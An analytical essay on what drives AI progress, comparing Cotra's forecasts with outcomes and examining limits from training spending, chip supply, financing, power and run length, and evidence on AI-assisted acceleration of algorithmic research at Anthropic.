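Cotra forecast all three quantities in her 2020 report, before most of this growth took place, which makes the report a useful test. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, answered the relevant questions.

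| | Cotra | Superforecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | $40 million in 2023, about $500 million in 2025 |
| Later growth in spending | 1.4× a year | 1.09× a year | Too early to tell |
| Growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.2× a year | 1.3–1.5× a year |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2–1.4× a year | 1.5× a year | 3–6× a year at the frontier |

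The growth rates are converted from the doubling and halving times in the forecasts. Most of them cover decades, so a few years of data can't show whether they are right. The superforecasters' rate for algorithms covers only image classification.

Cotra's spending forecast was fairly accurate. Reaching $1 billion in five years from GPT-3's estimated $2 million required growth of about 3.5× a year, the rate the dashboard now shows. Grok 4 cost about half of that $1 billion. But Hadshar notes that in her 2022 update, Cotra lowered her probability of a $1 billion run by 2025. The superforecasters finished in October 2022, and less than five months later GPT-4 passed their figure for the end of 2024.

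Cotra's growth rate for hardware is at the lower end of current estimates, but she had to revise the level. Her 2020 figure assumed Nvidia's V100, public rental prices and utilisation of one third. In 2022 she allowed for the A100, which was two to three times as powerful, for large buyers' discounts of a similar size, and for utilisation of about one half.

Her big error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. She started from Hernandez and Brown's rate for image classifiers, about 1.7× a year, then lowered it, in a passage Astral Codex Ten quotes. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI, which might also require progress on several problems at once. Both arguments were reasonable, but they made her forecast less accurate.

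Astral Codex Ten also attributes the low estimate of algorithmic progress to its starting point. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and measured progress can be much faster on harder ones. The post relies on John Crox's review of Cotra's forecast and Davidson's later model. Both projected that effective compute would grow about 3.6× a year, while Epoch AI's data gave 10.7×. The forecast would have been about 8.3× if it had assumed algorithmic progress of 3.0× instead of 1.3× and left everything else unchanged.

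By the post's figures, compute grew 3.6× a year and algorithms 3.0×, so compute contributed slightly more of the growth. The post's conclusion that algorithmic progress was "where all the action was" fairly describes the forecasting error, but not the growth.

### Scale first, algorithms first, or a tie

On its dashboard, Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", on the grounds that more compute, power and data have consistently improved performance. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* makes the narrower claim that most of the growth in notable models' training compute since 2010 came from higher spending.

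The second claim fits the evidence well. Whether the first holds depends on how fast algorithms improve and what counts as scale. If scale means training compute, it accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute when algorithms improve 3× a year, but 47% when they improve 6×. "Dominated" is a strong word for either figure. Including data in scale makes the comparison even harder, because better data also counts towards algorithmic efficiency.

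In an essay that predicted very rapid progress towards human-level AI, Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude (3.2×) a year. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", changes that let a model use more of its ability, such as turning a chatbot into an agent.

An equal split between compute and algorithms gives each half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2×, but compute's half has to cover both spending and hardware. If hardware contributes 1.43×, spending contributes only 2.2×, and algorithms are clearly the fastest of the three. The main weakness of the estimate is that 3.2× is too low for compute. Raising it to 5× cuts algorithms' share from 50% to 42%, slightly behind spending's 45%.

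The evidence for his algorithmic rate is also limited, coming mostly from image classifiers, with less data for language models. In his comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-4, compute rose 2,000- to 10,000-fold, while algorithms contributed a 10- to 100-fold gain. By those ranges, algorithms account for between 20% and 38% of the growth, well short of half.

The argument that algorithms have grown fastest depends largely on higher estimates of recent algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithms improve 10× a year. That rate would give algorithms 59% of the growth and spending 32%. His main reason for going above most published estimates is that they don't fully capture gains from post-training.

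That is a good reason to think the older estimates are too low for recent years, but it doesn't show that 10× is right. The essay presents the author's views, not the organisation's, and the lower end of his 80% interval is 2×. At that rate, algorithms would contribute 30% of the growth and spending 54%, so either could be the largest source within his interval.

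## How long can spending on training keep growing?

Spending on the largest training runs could probably keep growing 3.5× a year until about 2028. Growth at that rate until 2030 would require far more money, chips and power than developers now have. Longer runs can help, but only until about 2027 or 2028.

### The hardware behind a $43 billion run

If Grok 4 cost $250 million in July 2025, measured the same way as older models, growth of 3.5× a year would have brought the cost of a frontier training run to $1 billion in about August 2026. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $43 billion.

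Even $43 billion looks small next to the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

But the amortised cost of a run is much less than the money somebody has to find before it starts. At GPT-4's ratio of about 20 to 1, a $43 billion run needs about $860 billion of hardware, which is more than the four companies will spend in 2026. The table assumes that the cost of a run grows 3.5× a year and the companies' capital expenditure 1.8×:

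| Year | Cost of the run | Hardware needed | Capital expenditure of the four | Hardware as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 billion | $20 billion | $730 billion | 3% |
| 2027 | $3.5 billion | $70 billion | $1.3 trillion | 5% |
| 2028 | $12 billion | $245 billion | $2.4 trillion | 10% |
| 2029 | $43 billion | $860 billion | $4.3 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | $150 billion | $3 trillion | $7.7 trillion | 39% |

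The share nearly doubles each year because 3.5 ÷ 1.8 is about 1.9. A developer could buy this hardware over several years, and would also use it to serve customers and train later models. But 1.8× is a generous assumption for growth in capital expenditure. Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion in 2027, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion. These estimates imply growth of 1.4× to 1.6×. If capital expenditure grows 1.5× a year, the hardware for one run would cost 35% of it in 2029.

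The companies are also spending more cash than they generate. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle to the four and finds that the five together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

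### Can revenue pay for it?

OpenAI and Anthropic can answer these doubts by pointing to their sales, which have grown even faster than their training runs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies' combined revenue, extrapolated to a full year, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. That revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

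The total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price as revenue when customers buy through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may have slowed during 2026. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again, though You and Bye warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain for precise comparisons.

Most of this revenue already goes to compute. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on it in 2026, and Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter. Together that is about $90 billion a year, compared with $105 billion of annualised revenue. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* reports that the two companies burn through more than $30 billion a year, mostly because of training.

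For now, spending on the largest run can grow 3.5× a year without taking a bigger share of developers' compute budgets, since OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. A developer could also move money from experiments to the final run. If final runs still make up about 10% of its research compute spending, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, raising their share to 40% would pay for a fourfold increase. That would cover only 13 months of growth at the trend rate and leave much less compute for finding better methods.

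After that, the budgets have to keep growing. At 3.5× a year, $90 billion of compute spending becomes $3.9 trillion in three years, and revenue has to grow about as fast to support it. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's annual output, so the two companies would be spending nearly 4% of world output on compute. Spending that much is conceivable if AI takes over a large part of the economy's work by 2029, but it would be remarkable if AI were still a successful, ordinary software business.

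The companies' own projections are evidence that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was counting on spending growing 3.5× a year until 2028. According to SaaStr's *Anthropic just passed OpenAI in revenue*, OpenAI projects $121 billion of compute spending in 2028, along with a loss of $85 billion. That is growth of about 2× a year from the $16 billion it spent on compute in 2025. Anthropic's projected training costs peak at around $30 billion in the same period, which is also growth of about 2× a year from the reported $4.1 billion in 2025. Both companies may have raised their plans since, because revenue has grown so quickly.

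### Borrowing against future sales

A developer whose revenue is growing fast can borrow to expand before it has earned the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic obtained nearly $50 billion of debt financing for an expansion it announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

About $35 billion of this pays for Google's TPUs. Investors lend to a company that exists only to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans, and if it stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips. Broadcom, which supplies the hardware, has promised to cover much of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion lacks Broadcom's protection and pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are also repaid last.

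The remaining $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings for Anthropic to use, and Google has promised some support if Fluidstack can't pay the rent. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

Borrowing became harder that autumn. Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 bankers, fund managers and others involved in data-centre financing, and all said that raising money had become significantly more difficult within months (*Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*). The yield on the safest data-centre bonds rose from less than 5% at the start of 2026 to about 7% in October, and at least 18 riskier financings yielded 10% or more. A large European bank had nearly reached its lending limit for the sector, and some insurers had reached theirs months earlier.

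Loans for chips have fared worst. Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026) cites a Semafor report that investors fear these loans will outlast the chips' useful life. The head of the investment firm Ares said it would stay out of such loans because he didn't know how to judge how fast the chips lose value. This concern affects the terms on which a developer can borrow for a larger training run, since its chips are most of what it can offer as security.

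Higher interest rates alone wouldn't stop the growth. Two extra percentage points of interest on $1 billion of hardware would cost $20 million a year, while the hardware loses about $320 million in value over the same year at Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate. The greater danger is that lenders will refuse to lend more at any reasonable rate. A Citadel Securities analyst told Bloomberg that it may become hard to find investors who will take on more risk from the same handful of guarantors. Anthropic's deals depend on two of those guarantors, Google and Broadcom.

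If a $50 billion financing programme grew 3.5× a year, it would reach about $610 billion in two years. By comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together issued $218 billion of highly rated corporate bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. But Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, which would cost at least $760 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt.

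Still, the largest technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in the same week that Bloomberg described lenders' doubts. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX, now the owner of xAI, plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. That would be a 3.2× increase, close to the trend. Whether SpaceX can do this depends partly on how investors respond to a $40 billion chip loan that Goldman Sachs and Apollo began marketing in the autumn.

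### A growing share of the world's chips

The supply of chips limits the size of training runs, however much money developers have. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. If the computing power used in the largest training run grows 5× a year, that run's share of new capacity doubles every year.

The share was tiny in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, and that the total had tripled during the year. This means they sold about 13 million in 2025 alone. Grok 4 used an estimated 246 million H100-hours. Over 100 days, that would occupy about 100,000 chips, or 0.8% of the year's sales. Continuing both trends gives:

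| Year | H100-equivalents sold | Needed for a 100-day run | Share of the year's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 million | 0.1 million | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 33 million | 0.5 million | 1.5% |
| 2027 | 83 million | 2.6 million | 3% |
| 2028 | 210 million | 13 million | 6% |
| 2029 | 520 million | 64 million | 12% |
| 2030 | 1.3 billion | 320 million | 25% |

At this rate, a single run would take all of a year's new chips in 2032. Growth would have to slow long before that, because no developer gets all the new chips or can use all of its own for one run. OpenAI had about 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If a developer bought 12% of new chips and could use at most a third of them for its largest run, that run would reach its limit, 4% of new chips, in about the second half of 2027. A developer that bought 40% and could also use a third of them would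 reach its limit in about the middle of 2029.

These dates are rough. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales typically have a 90% interval of about 1.5× in either direction, and chips take time to install after delivery. The starting point matters more than either of these. If Grok 4 was still the largest run in 2026, that year's share was 0.3%, a fifth of the figure in the table. Growth of 5× a year from that level would reach each limit more than two years later.

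OpenAI and Anthropic have so far avoided part of this problem by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple their own capacity each year. If the world's capacity triples each year, they reach a share of about 80% in five years. If it grows only 2.5× a year, they reach that share in about three years.

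From then on, their computing capacity can grow only about as fast as the world's. Quadrupling it every year would require spending on chips to grow about 2.7× a year, even if performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029.

It is unclear whether chip supply will grow faster or slower than 2.5× a year. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The computing capacity of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In 2025, the main limits on AI chip production were memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. Memory was still scarce in late 2026.

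### Why runs can't keep getting longer

If training time grows 1.53× a year, as it did among top-10 models after 2018, a 100-day run becomes a year-long run in about three years. For top-5 language models since 2020, Epoch AI finds slower growth of 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3–1.5×). That trend passed 100 days around mid-2024, so it would reach a year in spring 2028.

A very long training run wastes money because it locks the developer into the chips and methods available at the start. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35× a year, and training methods become 3× more efficient each year. A developer who waits a year then gets about four times as much effective compute per dollar. If it needs a model in two years, it could start now and train for two years, or wait a year and train for one. With the same daily spending, the second plan gives about twice the effective compute,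 because it has half as many training days but each is about four times as productive.

Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* turns this trade-off into a formula, and *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*, a critique of that work, sets out the simplest version. Let *T* be the deadline, *S* the starting date and *g* the rate at which chips improve. The computation that a dollar buys by the deadline is then proportional to:

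(*T* – *S*) × e^(*gS*)

The first factor falls as the developer waits, while the second rises. Their product is largest when the length of the run, *T* – *S*, equals 1/*g*, where *g* is the rate of improvement. Progress in methods adds to *g*. With the rates in the example, *g* = ln 1.35 + ln 3, or about 1.4 a year, and the best length is 0.71 years, about 8.6 months.

That matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, the longest runs would reach this length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improve 6× a year instead of 3×, the formula gives less than six months.

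The original study also considered growing budgets. A developer that expects to have more money soon has another reason to wait, because it can then start with a larger cluster. If it couldn't upgrade its hardware during a run, the best run length was less than three months. Epoch AI left budget growth out of its later estimate because developers can now add new chips during a run.

By the same formula, a 12-month training run yields only about 6% less per dollar than an 8.6-month one. The loss grows to about 30% at 18 months and more than half at two years. Year-long runs are therefore plausible, but much longer ones would need a special reason.

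Longer training runs affect spending mainly by reducing the size of the cluster needed. If the cost of a run grows 3.5× a year and its length grows 1.4×, the hardware cost has to grow only 2.5× a year. Once runs stop getting longer, the hardware cost has to grow the full 3.5×. Extending a $43 billion run from three months to nine would cut the cost of the hardware it needs from $860 billion to about $330 billion. This one-time saving would offset less than ten months of growth at the trend rate.

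### Power and construction

A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so developers have to commit to one well before they need the capacity. If spending grows 3.5× a year, a developer starting construction has to plan for training runs that cost 14 times as much as its current ones. It still has to pay for the site if revenue then falls short.

The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. That is three times what a 100-day run on the 5× trend would have needed in mid-2026. Staying on the trend in mid-2027 would take about 950,000 H100s if the run lasted nine months, so Colossus 2 would be large enough for that too.

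Keeping to the trend is harder the following year. A nine-month run in mid-2028 would need about 4.7 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year, and at that rate would reach 6 million by January 2028. If Hyperion takes the record as planned, growth from Colossus 2 will have been only about 2.2× a year. Developers could spread a run over several sites, so the size of the largest one isn't an absolute limit.

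Power use also grows quickly. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Its computing capacity per watt had risen by about a third a year. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate and the largest run grows 5× a year, a 100-day run would need about 1.6 gigawatts in mid-2027, 6 in 2028 and 22 in 2029. Spreading the same computation over nine months would require a little over a third as much power. All AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, roughly as much as the state of New York.

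OpenAI's forecast implies that its power capacity will grow more slowly. The company expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will grow 2.5× a year from 2025, compared with about 3× a year in the two years before.

Sites with enough power are scarce, because a developer needs a large grid connection, permits and electrical equipment as well as land. Anthropic and Fluidstack are therefore using several builders at once, and the five sites in their programme range from 168 to 430 megawatts. This means they don't need to find a single very large site, but each project can still be late. Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were delivering capacity late.

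Late construction also makes it harder to borrow. Some contracts let customers leave if a data centre is delayed. One hedge fund told Bloomberg that it had turned down a deal because the customer could withdraw after a three-month delay. Investors became more worried about such clauses when Oracle sought to postpone payments if a huge data centre in New Mexico was late. Oracle had invoked force majeure, a clause that excuses a company from its obligations when something outside its control goes wrong.

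Executives at cloud companies don't agree that chips are the main constraint. In a panel discussion with three of them, The Information identified capital as the primary bottleneck. It cited Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, and put the total investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion. The cloud companies borrow heavily to buy chips, so a credit shortage would affect them sooner than Google or Microsoft. For a frontier developer, limits on chips and capital are hard to separate, because it has to pay for chips and buildings long before they bring in revenue.

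### Earlier predictions of a limit

In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned that the growth in training compute OpenAI had reported for 2012 to 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, was unsustainable because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties. They were right about that rate. If training compute had grown 10× a year from GPT-3, and FLOP per dollar had grown 1.44× a year, the largest run would have cost about $200 billion by May 2026, whereas the most expensive known run cost about $500 million.

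Rapid growth continued after that trend ended. Growth in training compute had already slowed to about two thirds as many doublings a year, yet the cost of the largest run still rose 250-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. So a growth rate can be unsustainable even when spending is still far below its limit.

Cotra expected spending on training to grow fast until a run cost $1 billion, and then to grow by about 1.4× a year. The trend has only just reached $1 billion, so the slowdown could still happen when she predicted. But current budgets give little reason to expect such an abrupt slowdown, since OpenAI and Anthropic each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute.

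In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, and the PYMNTS figures show that it did. The companies kept spending, which suggests that running out of internal cash makes growth in spending more dependent on lenders but doesn't stop it immediately.

Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030 concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 400 times the compute of Grok 4. To reach it by the end of 2030, the largest run has to grow 3× a year from July 2025. If FLOP per dollar rises 1.43× a year, spending has to grow about 2.1× a year. That is close to the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported projections, and much easier to finance than 3.5× a year. The run would cost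 about $28 billion, on the same basis as the $500 million estimate for Grok 4.

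## Can hardware and algorithms keep their pace, and which part will slow first?

Growth in spending will probably slow before progress in hardware or algorithms does. Compute per dollar can keep rising, though perhaps by less than the 43% a year implied by the growth of compute and cost. Algorithmic progress is harder to predict. It seems to have sped up in 2026 at one leading developer, Anthropic, but research needs compute too, so slower growth in spending would probably slow algorithmic progress as well.

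### What can still make chips better value

Some ways of getting more computation per dollar work only once:

| Change | Largest gain | Years of growth it replaces, at 43% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training with 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4× | 3.9 |
| A fall in the seller's gross margin from 75% to 50% | 2× | 1.9 |
| Replacing Nvidia's GB300 with a chip priced near production cost | 2.5× | 2.6 |

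From 4 bits, chip makers can halve the length of numbers at most twice more. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four, so rounding errors make each halving harder to use in training. But recent progress doesn't depend on shorter numbers, because Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year already adjusts for their length.

The last row of the table compares the GB300 with Google's TPU v6e. It overlaps with the second row, because much of the 2.5× comes from not paying a seller's margin. Spending has plenty of room to shift toward such chips, since the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together made up only about 5% of chip spending in late 2025. Epoch AI notes that Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs directly to other companies, but those buyers probably pay more than Google does and so gain less.

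Gains from smaller transistors, better packaging and faster memory can continue for longer. Smaller transistors fit more arithmetic into the same area of silicon, but they can't shrink forever, and shrinking them further may become too expensive before it becomes physically impossible. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in semiconductors has already required more and more research.

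Packaging several pieces of silicon as one chip raises performance per chip much more than performance per dollar, because two pieces cost roughly twice as much as one. From the P100 to the GB300, higher prices offset about a third of the doublings in performance.

Memory bandwidth may be the tightest limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that a dollar bought only about 7% more of it each year. Reinforcement learning depends more on bandwidth than pre-training does, so it may gain less from each new chip.

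The next test is Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. If a new generation arrives every two years, each has to offer about twice the computation per dollar of the last to sustain growth of 43% a year. Reported server price increases for early 2027 go as high as 17%. If Rubin costs that much more per chip than Blackwell, it needs about 2.4 times the performance. If the same gain in computation per dollar took three years instead of two, growth would be only about 27% a year.

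### Why algorithmic progress might slow

If the largest gains from new methods appear only in larger runs, they will stop growing when compute does. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and "min" means the smaller of the two. Suppose both equal 100, which gives a capability of 10,000. If researchers improve *A* tenfold but *T* stays at 100, capability is still 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Real progress is more flexible than this. Researchers may also have favoured methods for large runs because they expected runs to grow, and they could look for other methods if compute stopped growing.

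Algorithmic progress also depends on how much developers spend on research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research effort also roughly tripled, with staff growing 2–3× a year and chips about 3×. On those figures, if research effort grew only 1.5× a year, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to about 1.5× a year as well.

This pattern is common outside AI. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites work by Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort rose while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. Progress can keep its pace even as ideas get harder to find, because more people can work in parallel and build on shared results, but it slows if the effort stops growing.

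AI could relieve this constraint by doing the research, but it may help with only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls by 49.5%, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles, and further work on the same step gains almost nothing. Some steps also have little room to improve. Software that already reaches half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can help with the remaining steps.

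### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence for acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

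Anthropic's assessments had been more cautious. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5× in the card for Opus 5.5, about two months later. In a later card, for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.7×. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

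METR also doubts the July conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Suppose scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute had been growing 15× a year. METR's figure of 1.9 times the old pace would then mean growth of 15^1.9, or about 170×, a year. If training compute still grows 5× a year, algorithms and data must supply the remaining 34× a year. That is too fast to accept as a general rate on this evidence, and some of the gain probably comes from training aimed at the kinds of tasks in the index.

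The estimate also depends on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when models from other developers are included. By the same conversion, 1.4× implies algorithmic progress of about 9× a year and 1.1× implies about 4×. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

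Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to say by how much.

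For now, AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because making an employee faster doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

### AI labour or research compute?

There is also a dispute about why Anthropic sped up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing their ideas. His calculation uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

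pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. If AI doubles the labour and research compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. If research compute doubles too, progress becomes twice as fast, and AI labour alone would provide less than half of that increase. With research compute included, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

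Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, rather than from a published record of its experiments. But the argument is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic's total compute spending grows 4× a year. If Tadepalli is right, the recent acceleration depends heavily on growing budgets and would weaken if they stopped growing.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Its researchers have little confidence in this conclusion because their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

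### Can the feedback sustain itself?

AI that speeds up AI research leads to better AI, which speeds up the research further. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. In that case, algorithmic progress could keep accelerating after spending levelled off.

Their condition multiplies three numbers:

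return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the log growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the log growth in research effort. With both tripling each year, it equals 1. For the last term, one estimate is that multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index. The middle term, the gain in research productivity from each extra point, therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

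Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point in a model's score raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value would be even further below the threshold.

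This conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve, however. If efficiency grew 10× a year instead of 3×, and research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The threshold would equal the estimate if efficiency grew about 7× a year, a rate well within the uncertainty about recent progress.

Other corrections would lower the estimated return to research. One is for research effort, which may now be growing much faster than 3× a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Another is for scale-dependence. If algorithmic gains depend on scale, the historical rate includes gains that came from larger training runs and not from research.

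Anson Ho weighed these effects in the February essay for Epoch AI. He didn't rule out a runaway feedback loop, but he concluded that it was less likely than he had thought, mainly because he expected compute to be a strong bottleneck. METR's later findings make continued acceleration more plausible, though they don't show that it could continue without more compute.

### What a compute slowdown would delay

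*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates what happens if compute growth slows and no such feedback replaces it. The paper measures capability by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. The horizon for 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

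Their model has two equations:

time horizon = *F*(*A* × *C*)

yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1–β) × *E*^λ

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *C* is training compute and *E* is compute for experiments. The function *F* converts effective compute into a time horizon. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ ÷ β times that of *E*, so slower growth in experiment compute eventually slows algorithmic progress.

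Whitfill and his co-authors also assume that training and experimental compute grow together, and that time horizons and total research compute have both grown at constant rates. Under these assumptions, the time horizon's exponential growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

One test of part of the model compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Straight lines on logarithmic scales, all with the same slope, explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each group of results. Correcting for how well each AI model's compute was split between size and training data raised this to 95%. The fit is good, but it comes from only two families, and the largest models did slightly worse than it predicts.

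For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending. In these projections, compute grows at close to the past rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assumed growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that FLOP per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
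| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. The delays also grow if compute has diminishing returns, and there are hints of this in the results for the largest models. In that case, models reach one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

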